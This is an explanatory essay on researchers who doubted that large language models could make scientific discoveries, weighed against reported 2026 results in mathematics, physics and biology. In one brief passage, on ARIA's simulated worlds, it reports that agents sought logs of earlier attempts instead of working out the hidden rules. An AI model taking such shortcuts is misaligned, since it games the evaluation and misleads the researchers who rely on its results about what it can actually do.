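# AI researchers who doubt that large language models can make scientific discoveries

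## Patel's question: why had models that know so much discovered nothing?

Between 2023 and 2025, several prominent people in artificial intelligence doubted that large language models could make scientific discoveries. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, asked why systems that had absorbed so much knowledge never combined two known facts into a new one. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thought that the models answered questions well but did not ask new ones. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, believed that they lacked an understanding of the world behind the text. François Chollet, who designed a well-known series of puzzle tests for AI, doubted that they could cope with real novelty. In 2026 such models solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so the claim that they discover nothing is out of date. But the four doubts were somewhat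 different, and some have held up better than others.

### Language models, reinforcement learning and Lean

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. During training, the network predicts each next token in an enormous quantity of text, and the training process adjusts its numbers to make the right token more probable. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, explained to Patel in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* in 2023 why predicting tokens teaches a model so much. A good prediction of what follows "two plus two equals" requires the answer. If Chuck removes an object from a room while Mary is away, a good continuation of the story requires keeping track of what Mary believes.

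Reinforcement learning adds a different objective. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores each one, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Amodei said in the same interview that the drawback is that someone has to design the scoring, whereas the text itself supplies the objective for next-token prediction. Scoring is easier to design in a verifiable domain, a field such as mathematics or programming where a computer can check an answer quickly and reliably. From about 2024, AI companies used this method on large collections of mathematical and coding problems, and their models began to write long stretches of working before answering, in which they try an approach, test it and drop it if it fails. Nobody needs to have written the solution beforehand. The models of 2023 had little of this training. Amodei said then that they made "really dumb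 mistakes" even on relatively simple theorems, and they had no broad ability to correct their own errors.

Lean can check proofs. It is a programming language in which a person or machine spells out every definition and inference, and most users build on Mathlib, a shared library of formal definitions and theorems. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. Because one program can have bugs, Lean's developers also advise people to export a finished proof and run it through separately written checkers, as *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains. A proof that passes these checks establishes the statement exactly as written in Lean, but people still have to confirm that this statement means what mathematicians intend.

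### The question of 2023 and the first replies

Patel asked Amodei this question in a Dwarkesh Podcast episode released on 8 August 2023. (In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says this was "only two years ago", which is off by more than a year.) Patel said that the models had memorized nearly everything people had written down, yet had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He argued that a moderately intelligent person with the same memory would notice that two things cause the same symptom and infer a cure.

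Patel's question has force because LLMs remember facts from so many fields. Human specialists know one field well and a few others slightly, so two related facts can go unconnected for decades if nobody reads both literatures. An LLM has read both, so it should have an advantage in connecting them even if its reasoning is mediocre.

Amodei mostly agreed with Patel. He thought the models had ordinary creativity, enough to write a sonnet in the style of Cormac McCarthy, but had made no big discoveries, and he suspected that their skill was still too low. Asked why their huge memory had not made up for that, he said "I don't really have an answer". He expected that it would in biology, because a biologist has to know a great many things, while a physicist has to think and come up with a formula. He guessed that the models were "just on the cusp" of putting what they knew together.

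In 2023, a blogger at the economics site Marginal Revolution answered that the models had made such connections and nobody had asked for them. In a later post, *Dwarkesh's Question*, the blogger found this "less clear" and repeated Patel's report that he had received no good answers.

The most detailed early reply came from the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*. Gwern pointed to two things that human researchers have and LLMs lack. The first is continual learning. An LLM's weights stay fixed once training ends, so it is like a person who can't form new memories, and Gwern knew of no such person who had produced major new work. The second is thinking without being given a task, since an LLM computes only when it receives a prompt. People have ideas in the shower about things they last considered years ago, which Gwern connected with the brain's default mode network, a set of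 regions that becomes active when a person isn't concentrating on anything.

The remedy was a background process called the "day-dreaming loop". A program draws two items at random from a store of facts and instructs a generator model to look for a non-obvious connection between them, such as an analogy, a shared problem or a contradiction. A critic model then scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Anything that scores well goes back into the store, where later draws can pair it with something else. Pairs are enough because a useful combination of three facts can arise in two rounds, provided that one of the pairs within it seemed interesting enough to keep. The scheme depends on ideas being easier to judge than to invent.

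Searching every pair of known facts for valuable ideas would be a large but possible task, and filtering the results looks harder. As an illustration, a store of a million facts contains 1,000,000 × 999,999 ÷ 2 pairs, or about 500 billion. At one second per pair, a single model would need some 16,000 years to go through them, but 10,000 copies working in parallel would need a little under 20 months. Suppose that one pair in a million hides a valuable idea, which makes 500,000 of them, and that the critic wrongly approves just 1% of the worthless pairs. It would then pass about 5 billion worthless pairs, or 10,000 for every good idea. In mathematics, a proof checker can reject nearly all the false ideas, but it can't identify which of the true ones are interesting. Medicine has no equivalent short of laboratory experiments or clinical trials.

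Gwern called the expense a "daydreaming tax" and guessed, from the human case, that it would be at most about 20 to 1 over ordinary use. But Gwern also said that a good solution might cost a hundred times as much as the plain model's. The tax would be hard to optimize away, since the most far-fetched pairs may be the ones that matter. Because few customers would pay it, Gwern expected AI companies to run such systems for themselves and use the results to train smaller, cheaper models.

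### The mathematical record of 2026

In early August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) picked out two. One was the first construction of a non-sofic group, which showed that finite permutations cannot approximate every group (the algebraic structure that describes symmetries). The other concerned the number of points needed to guarantee a single-coloured triangle when every line between the points has one of k colours. The model proved that this number grows faster than exponentially in k. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see that problem solved in his lifetime.

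The Navier–Stokes problem followed on 8 September. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for roughly 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can, by showing that a singularity can form in finite time. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the work was done by 10,000 agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's figures. The agents took about 88 hours to resolve the problem and another 17 to produce the Lean version. They sent one another 2.7 million messages and produced about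 130 billion tokens, which would have cost some $6.5 million at the public price of OpenAI's best available model.

The October release was cheaper and much broader. On the 6th OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analyse the release in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model produced results on 9% of them. The company presented 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result used the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

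One of the October papers was about the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in number theory. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how regularly the prime numbers occur. The interesting zeros all lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver at each edge. The model ruled them out in an eighth of the strip on each side. Leech and colleagues report that the paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which is very close to the kind of connection Patel had asked about.

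Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the whole hypothesis, made with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to n is about what it would be if each number x were prime with probability 1/ln(x), with an error of the order of √n. For n = 10²⁴, leaving constants and logarithms aside, October's result limited the error to about 10²¹, and the full hypothesis limits it to about 10¹².

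Volunteers checked the proof within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two independent tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Several proof checkers accepted it, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof by 99.6%, to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) noted that several AI results had needed retraction, but so far none with a Lean certificate.

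Models produced these results by working on problems that people had set them, without a daydreaming loop. The results fit Amodei's guess about skill better than Gwern's about a missing faculty, at least for questions that somebody has already posed. The quip that nobody had asked also fits the models of 2026, though not those of 2023. Gwern expected discovery to need massive search, which was true of Navier–Stokes but not of the typical October result.

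### Human guidance, counterexamples and unreadable proofs

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of LLMs, called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought the public had misread it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) argued that AI had not solved the problem alone. A brilliant mathematician had steered Claude for months, and as far as Marcus could tell, current AI could not have solved it without that guidance.

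Alpöge's own account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, supports part of this. Alpöge chose the line of attack, which was to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, and found the place in the real problem where they might carry over. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His example is technical. The argument descends from the mathematician Stepanov's proof of an analogous theorem, which depends on counting a root several times over, and whole numbers offer no obvious counterpart to that. A chain of operations called theta lifts could imitate it, and Claude suggested using √X steps for a sum of length X. Although a person set the direction, the model contributed steps that astonished an expert, and it would be odd to call its share of the collaboration retrieval or clerical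 work.

The October results are a better test of how much guidance the models need, because the models received so little. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. However, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, and the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis did not come from the standard procedure.

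The Navier–Stokes case is less clear. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on the problem for almost a year with the help of Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI launched its agents on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. In statements quoted by Willison, the company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that the proofs differ significantly. It also says it is unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Even on OpenAI's account, then, people contributed a reason to believe the problem was worth trying that week, which no prompt contains.

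In August, Gowers had raised a different doubt, asking whether LLMs were mainly good at finding counterexamples. Almost all of the most famous problems they had solved by then were solved that way. A single exception refutes a claim about every object of some kind, and a fast, persistent search might be unusually good at finding one. But Gowers warned that it is hard to say what counts as finding a counterexample. The Russian mathematician Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. With a little logical rearrangement, one can describe this as finding a single number, the point beyond which the rule holds, but nobody would call that number a counterexample.

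The autumn's results weakened the suspicion. Only 78 of the 372 October problems, or 21%, ended in counterexamples. The Navier–Stokes result fits the old pattern, since a singularity is a counterexample to the hope that smooth flows stay smooth, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not, since it establishes a claim about every one of infinitely many zeros. Gowers had also reasoned that if LLMs were better than people at every part of mathematics, their speed would already have produced a flood of results. Eight weeks later there was something like a flood, although the model produced no result on nine in ten of the problems it tried.

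In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede raise a different objection, that a proof should be intelligible and shareable. Mathematicians prize proofs because in principle anyone with the training can go through one and see for themselves why the theorem holds. A formal proof that only a machine can follow gives certainty without that insight. The objection applies to the Riemann proof as Alpöge released it, with no paper for people to read. Alpöge's explanation, as Torres (2026) reports in *No. 035*, was that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The objection applies less well to the rest of the year's results, since OpenAI published a written version of the Navier–Stokes proof and the October results appeared as papers.

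Aaronson agrees that mathematicians will be content only when they can explain and rebuild the ideas themselves, and expects that to take years. Cutting the program to 76,000 lines helps but does not yet provide an explanation. But this objection concerns what mathematicians gain from a proof, and it doesn't change the fact that the Riemann hypothesis, an open question on 19 November, is now a theorem.

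Marcus's remaining point, that success in mathematics may not carry over to other fields, is harder to answer with mathematical results. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib, more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people or more had built over years. Biology and business have nothing like it. Marcus compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which was astonishing but led to little outside chess.

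On 13 November 2026, a week before the Riemann proof appeared, Patel returned to the question he had asked Amodei. He wrote that in mathematics the models now do exactly this "search-and-match discovery", on such a scale that OpenAI was publishing hundreds of results that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had spent decades trying to reach. He notes that models that could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and solved a Millennium problem in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that the models show little sign of asking powerful questions, and Patel replies that they solved the Millennium problem without that ability. Patel limits his verdict to "a wholly verifiable domain like mathematics", though the example in his original question was a medical cure.

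## Wolf: models answer questions but do not ask new ones

In March 2025, Thomas Wolf wrote in *The Einstein AI model* that he was "quite convinced" models would soon produce at least one proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians. His view therefore already allowed for some of what happened in mathematics in 2026. He did not count such a proof as a great discovery, because somebody else would have posed the problem. He doubted whether models could find the questions.

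### Amodei's prediction and Wolf's reply

Wolf was replying to Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and can carry out tasks lasting weeks. Amodei guessed that it could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, and called this the "compressed 21st century". "Country of Einsteins" is Wolf's wording, and his summary broadens the prediction to all the century's scientific discoveries, whereas Amodei made it for biology, medicine and neuroscience.

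Amodei also listed five things that intelligence cannot simply overcome. Experiments take time, because cells grow at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, laws and institutions slow things down, and physics sets hard limits. For reasons like these, he was very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year. Wolf instead doubted that the machines would be geniuses.

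Wolf's argument draws on his own career. He had been a straight-A student who could predict the exam questions, but as a doctoral student he was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher. He couldn't invent anything that wasn't already in a book, except "a rather useless variation of a known theory". He concluded that being a great scientist takes more than being a very good student, and that doing well at school might even get in the way. He thought AI companies were building good students. They wanted obedient assistants, and they measured progress with tests such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, which contain very hard questions with known answers. He thought that continuing this approach would produce "a country of yes-men on servers".

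Wolf's disappointment in graduate school is one person's experience, and so weak evidence about neural networks. His point about measurement is stronger. Companies can train a model towards whatever they can score, but there is no answer key for questions that no one has asked yet.

Some readers offered Wolf a counterexample from the board game Go. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a 37th move that professionals would hardly have considered, and it won. Wolf calls the move a straight-A answer to a question already defined by the rules of Go. He says the Einstein-level achievement would have been inventing Go, and that the equivalent in mathematics would be connecting two unrelated fields to open a new area of research. He admits that this is a very high standard, and estimates that all of science produces one or two such advances a year.

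Wolf went further in June 2025, when he told Nolan (2025), in *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’*, that asking the question is the hard part of science and that the answer is then often "quite obvious". This can't be right as a general rule, because Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859 and the answer took 167 years.

### What lies between known ideas

Wolf calls what the models do instead "manifold filling". A manifold is, roughly, a curved surface, and he pictures human knowledge as a fabric with gaps that the models fill in. The technical term is interpolation. For example, a cubic metre of water weighs about 998 kg at 20°C and 992 kg at 40°C. Someone who knows only these two figures can draw a straight line between them and estimate 995 kg at 30°C, which is nearly right. Extending the line to −10°C gives about 1,007 kg. But water has frozen by then, which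 can't be inferred from the two measurements, and a cubic metre of ice weighs only about 920 kg.

"Between" has a clear meaning for temperatures but not for ideas, because nobody knows what the axes are. A language model represents a piece of text by thousands of numbers, and with that many, almost nothing new lies strictly between old things. If someone measures one property of 100 examples, a new example of the same kind will fall inside the known range about 98% of the time. With 1,000 independent properties, the chance that it falls inside the range on every one is about two in a billion. By this standard LLMs constantly go beyond their data. If a looser standard counts any combination of known things as "between" them, LLMs never do, but neither do most scientists, since a historian can nearly always describe a discovery afterwards as a combination of two things already known.

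*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) starts from the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method that uses the things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample missed. If one in twenty of the facts in a model's training data appeared only once, then about one in twenty of the next facts from the same source would be new to it. Discoveries have to come from this missing part. The paper places them on a small frontier of conjectures, with a vast number of falsehoods beyond it, and finds that the frontier does not fully separate discoveries from hallucinations. On this view, a model can easily make guesses that go beyond its training data, but it is hard to know which of them are any good.

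Wolf thought the models' failure to ask questions was one reason they had not produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. In 2026, models working on other people's mathematical questions connected known methods on a large scale, which showed that they could make such connections without asking new questions.

### Copernicus, Einstein and CRISPR

Wolf's historical examples are weaker than they seem. He says Copernicus put the sun at the centre against all the knowledge of his day, but Aristarchus of Samos had proposed this in the third century BC, and Copernicus knew of the proposal. Wolf is right that Einstein failed his first entrance exam for ETH Zurich, but Einstein was 16, about two years younger than the usual applicant, and did very well in mathematics and physics.

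Special relativity is a better example, though Wolf makes it sound as if only daring led Einstein to assume that light has the same speed for every observer. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts what came next. Many physicists kept the ether and assumed that something hid its effects. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it shrink just enough to cancel the expected signal. He also had most of the equations of special relativity, but treated the altered time in them as a mathematical device. Einstein said that it was simply time and dropped the ether, which is close to what Wolf means by questioning what one has learned.

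Wolf gets the dates wrong for CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. He writes that biologists had regarded it as a bacterial immune system since the 1980s, and that 25 years passed before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. The Japanese researchers who came across the repeated DNA sequences in 1987 did not know what they were for. Biologists suggested an immune function in 2005 and demonstrated it in 2007. Doudna and Charpentier published their method for cutting DNA at a chosen place in 2012, so the gap was about five years, and laboratories spent much of it finding out which molecules did the cutting. The question of how to cut DNA at a chosen place was not new either. Geneticists had been building other tools to do this since the 1990s, though CRISPR worked much better.

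Amodei gives the same 1980s date and the same 25-year delay, so the correction weakens his argument too. He used the delay as evidence that cleverer people could have made the discovery much earlier, but most of that time went to experimental work, which he says intelligence can't skip.

### Zahavy's version: the missing jump

The strongest later statement of Wolf's doubt came from Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that LLMs have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction. He takes this division of reasoning from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who illustrated it with a bag of beans. Deduction guarantees its conclusion. If all the beans in the bag are white and these beans came from the bag, then these beans are white. Induction generalizes from a sample, so if every bean drawn so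 far has been white, then probably all the beans in the bag are. Abduction begins with something that needs explaining. There are white beans on the table, and they would be there if someone had taken them from the bag, so perhaps someone did.

His case study is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, because there was so little evidence from which to induce it. Newton's theory was extremely accurate. The mass that resists a push and the mass that gravity pulls on were equal to within one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and might have added Vulcan instead of changing the theory.

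Einstein instead began in 1907 by imagining a person falling from a roof. He realized that the person would feel no gravity. Conversely, a physicist in a closed lift accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects hit the floor at the same time, whatever they were made of, just as on Earth. Einstein proposed that being in the accelerating lift was physically the same as being at rest on Earth, an idea called the equivalence principle.

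Zahavy counts the years up to 1912 as a time of physical ideas like this one, and the struggle from 1913 to 1915 as deduction. With the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, Einstein had something very near the right equations by 1913, but they rejected them because of a mistaken assumption about weak, unchanging gravity. The final version came in November 1915:

R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κT_ik

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, the right side describes the energy and momentum of matter, and κ is a constant. Zahavy thinks that a modern LLM, given Einstein's assumptions, could plausibly derive this equation and catch the mistake of 1913. It might even notice that the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations contradicts Newton's absolute time. But he thinks it could not come up with the equivalence principle. He proposes giving the AI a world model, a simulator that predicts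 the results of its actions, so that it could run thought experiments such as cutting the cable of an imaginary lift.

Zahavy's history is more convincing than his conclusion that LLMs are "structurally incapable" of such a step. He reports no experiment. He grants that François Chollet's ARC puzzles, in which a solver infers a hidden rule from a few examples, already test the explanatory leap, and says that they leave out only the physical imagination. If so, a model that solves them can perform abduction and lacks only a body. It isn't clear that a real or simulated body would have helped. People had always felt themselves fall, and physicists had already written that the two masses were equal. The argument from the tiny errors in Newton's theory is also weaker than it seems, because an LLM does not need a new training signal for each new idea. The models of 2026 found their proofs by reasoning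 after training had ended.

### Models that know nothing after 1900

Wolf suggested taking a discovery that a model doesn't know about and seeing whether the model starts to ask the right questions. This is difficult because models have been trained on text about nearly every discovery. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposed assessing AI systems on whether they can independently rediscover known breakthroughs. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on what people knew up to 1911 to see whether it would arrive at general relativity. That cutoff is too late for Zahavy's purposes, because Einstein had published the equivalence principle in 1907 and the training data would already contain the jump the model is supposed to make.

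*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that prompting a modern model to pretend it is in the past produces convincing results, and concluded that only training from scratch on old text is guaranteed to keep later ideas out. Several groups have now trained models this way, and Zhang (张, 2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, summarises their results from a report in *Nature*. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900. He then gave it the lift thought experiment and descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed, imitating the phrasing of old physics without grasping how the phenomena were related.

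Hla's models had a lot of help. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, that version was first trained on 22 billion tokens of old text, then trained with reinforcement learning to explain why 19th-century physics fails to account for particular observations. So somebody had already told the model which observations matter and that the accepted theory is wrong, which Wolf considers the hard part.

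Later knowledge also gets into models trained on old text, because historical archives contain wrong dates. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained *Talkie*, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Zhang reports that Levine's 1930 model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes two ways to measure such leaks, using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. One is to measure how improbable the model rates a description of each event, since events after the cut-off should be rated more improbable. The other is to ask the model about the events directly, since a correct answer about a later one suggests a leak.

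Even a clean failure would be hard to interpret. Today's largest models are trained on tens of trillions of tokens, around a hundred times as much as Talkie and a thousand times as much as Hla's model. The results of a weak model limited to the physics of 1900 can't show what a strong one would do with the same knowledge, and it is unclear whether enough old text survives to train a strong one.

An easier approach is to disguise the discovery. In an experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a model with 20 billion parameters had to say which of two rival accounts was the real reinterpretation, for example relativity or Lorentz's ether. It was right 87% of the time with the original names and 48% of the time, about chance, with neutral labels. It still got relativity right every time, because the formula identifies the theory. The overall drop suggests that the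 model was partly remembering answers rather than judging the accounts. Two of the five cases were constructed for the experiment, so the model could not have remembered them, yet its score on those fell from 83% to 25%. It must therefore also have been relying on what the words meant.

The British research agency ARIA avoids using history by inventing simulated worlds with hidden rules. ARIA (2026) found that agents in early runs sometimes looked for logs of previous attempts instead of working out the rules. Blocking access to the logs fixes that problem, but someone else still chooses the question the agents work on.

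### Physics problems and a disputed enzyme

The clearest measurement of the gap between answering and asking comes from theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems that would typically take a world expert a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, solved 49 of them for a total of about $116. Graders initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but the experts then found mistakes in their own solutions. Without the web it still solved 46, so it must have memorized much of the literature.

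The only problem that no model solved required working backwards from a curve to an equation that would produce it, which is a little like Zahavy's abduction. But it was one of 50 problems, and its solution involved a play on the wording.

Chandra and colleagues call their collection "turn-the-crank" problems, which apply known techniques to extend a known result. Physicists also have to build theories, decide what to ask of them and turn those questions into calculations before there is anything to solve. In the team's experience, agents are poor at this. When asked for new problems, they dwell on details that a person might find uninteresting, and when a problem proves too hard, they seldom switch to an easier one that is just as interesting. This is the best support for Wolf from people who use the current models, although the team says that it can't quantify this and that others may have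 had different experiences.

In biology, it is hard to tell whether a model or a person asked the question. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. CNN (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reported an objection from Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. Mestre called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them. If Mestre is right about the guidance, people supplied the question behind the agents'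 search. As of early October nobody knew what the system does, much as nobody knew what CRISPR did in 1987.

### Ord, Patel and the hundred-year check

Toby Ord's *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026) makes this case about mathematics. Ord points out that more statements would fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that proved one every microsecond would never reach the interesting ones by going through them all. Mathematicians somehow go almost straight to good questions. Ord sees very little evidence that AI can, though he does not say that it can't. He argues that there is no good benchmark for questions, and therefore no good reward for training models to ask them.

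Ord also argues that a question can account for half the work or more. If a theorem takes 1,000 bits to write down, the question of whether it is true already contains 999 of them, and the answer adds one. This is correct when the answer is only yes or no, but mathematicians want a proof. By Ord's measure, a request for a proof contains only the bits left after subtracting those in the proof. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line, but its proof takes 76,000 lines even after shortening.

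Working on a proof can also involve asking new questions. In May 2026 an AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 80-year-old claim about how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. The MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, whom Zhang quotes, called this genuine conceptual progress because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions along the way. The AI was still combining ideas from the literature, but inventing a useful intermediate concept is a modest version of what Wolf and Ord say models lack.

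Patel replies that models solved a Millennium problem without asking powerful questions. He accepts Ord's description but disputes how much it matters. He agrees that asking such questions matters in mathematics, where the purpose is to understand, and where inventing group theory was worth far more than settling any one conjecture. He thinks AI research is the reverse, because companies want recipes that make training work better and don't care much whether a theory comes with them. A machine that only solves well-defined problems would therefore be enormously valuable there. He may well be right about AI research, but that doesn't help with the new theories of nature that Wolf had in mind.

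In a conversation with Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, Patel raises a further difficulty. He suggests that it can take a hundred years to confirm that a new concept was worth having (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Grant Sanderson*). Their example is the search for a formula that solves fifth-degree equations. In the 18th century, Lagrange noticed that the formula for the fourth degree depends on a kind of symmetry. Rearranging the four letters in (a + b)(c + d) gives only three different values, which makes it possible to reduce a fourth-degree equation to a third-degree one. For the fifth degree, he needed an expression in five letters with only three or four values, and he couldn't find one. He didn't solve the problem, but he had asked the right sort of question. About fifty years later, Abel proved that no general formula exists, and Galois turned the study of such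 symmetries into the beginnings of group theory. The academy rejected Galois's papers, which were not very coherent, and many people worked on the idea over roughly a century before mathematicians agreed on its value.

Reinforcement learning on quick, checkable rewards would not have rewarded Galois's work, because its value was recognised slowly. This is a reason to expect current training to neglect such work. It is also a reason for caution about Wolf's claim, since a model might already have asked an excellent question that nobody has recognised. But recognition isn't always slow, and Sanderson notes that people could tell straight away that general relativity was a good theory.

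## LeCun: models retrieve and cannot invent

In March 2025, the month of Wolf's essay, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz put Patel's question to Yann LeCun on the Big Technology Podcast. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, replied that people should expect discoveries from AI, but not from LLMs. He was more doubtful than Wolf, who thought that models would soon answer very hard questions. LeCun said that an LLM might make people feel they had a PhD sitting next to them, but that it would really be "a system with gigantic memory and retrieval ability", and could not "invent solutions to new problems".

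LeCun gave two reasons for thinking that LLMs cannot invent. The first is that an LLM learns to produce answers that fit the statistics of its training text and has no mechanism for searching for a solution. The second is that text contains too little information about the physical world. These are separate claims, since a system could be inventive in mathematics but unable to predict what happens when someone drops a cup.

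### Retrieved answers and new ones

In an earlier episode, Kantrowitz had asked ChatGPT what happens to a sheet of paper held level in both hands when the left hand lets go, and he believed its convincing but wrong answer. When he repeated the test in 2025, it correctly answered that the left side would drop. LeCun thought that somebody at OpenAI might have seen the question and trained the model on the answer. He said that nobody could do this for every question, because there are infinitely many.

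That may be what happened, but the same reply could explain away a correct answer to any question people can already answer. A better test would use a problem nobody has solved.

In October 2025, people at OpenAI mistook retrieval for invention, much as LeCun would have predicted. Kevin Weil, a vice-president at the company, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the hundreds of problems left behind by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had done something useful, but it had found solutions that other people had already published. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website that records which of the problems are still open, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

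Seven months later an AI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and this time there was no published answer to find. There was none for the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs either. If the models produced these results by recombining known methods, as they did in October's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, then recombining known methods is enough to solve new problems, which LeCun had denied.

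### Errors that multiply

LeCun also has an older, mathematical argument for why LLMs should fail at long answers. An LLM writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. Suppose that every token has a probability e of sending the answer off course for good. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability

(1 − e)^n

With e = 0.001, an answer of 100 tokens is right about 90% of the time, one of 1,000 tokens about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about one time in 22,000. With a smaller e, the probability of a right answer still approaches zero as answers get longer, but more slowly.

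The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely everywhere. In a real proof, most tokens are routine, and the risk is concentrated in a few hard decisions. More importantly, the formula assumes the model can never recover from an error. Suppose the model writes its 10,000 tokens in 100 steps of 100 tokens each, and a program checks each step before the model goes on. About 90% of steps are right the first time. If the checker catches every mistake and the model rewrites the steps that fail, it needs about 111 attempts on average to complete all 100 steps, so it writes about 11% more tokens. Even if the checker misses one mistake in a hundred, the finished answer is right about 90% of the time.

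The first version of the Riemann proof was 17.4 million lines long. To have an even chance of writing it correctly in a single pass, without corrections, a model would have to make fewer than one fatal error per 25 million lines on average. Such accuracy isn't necessary, because Lean reports errors and a model can try again.

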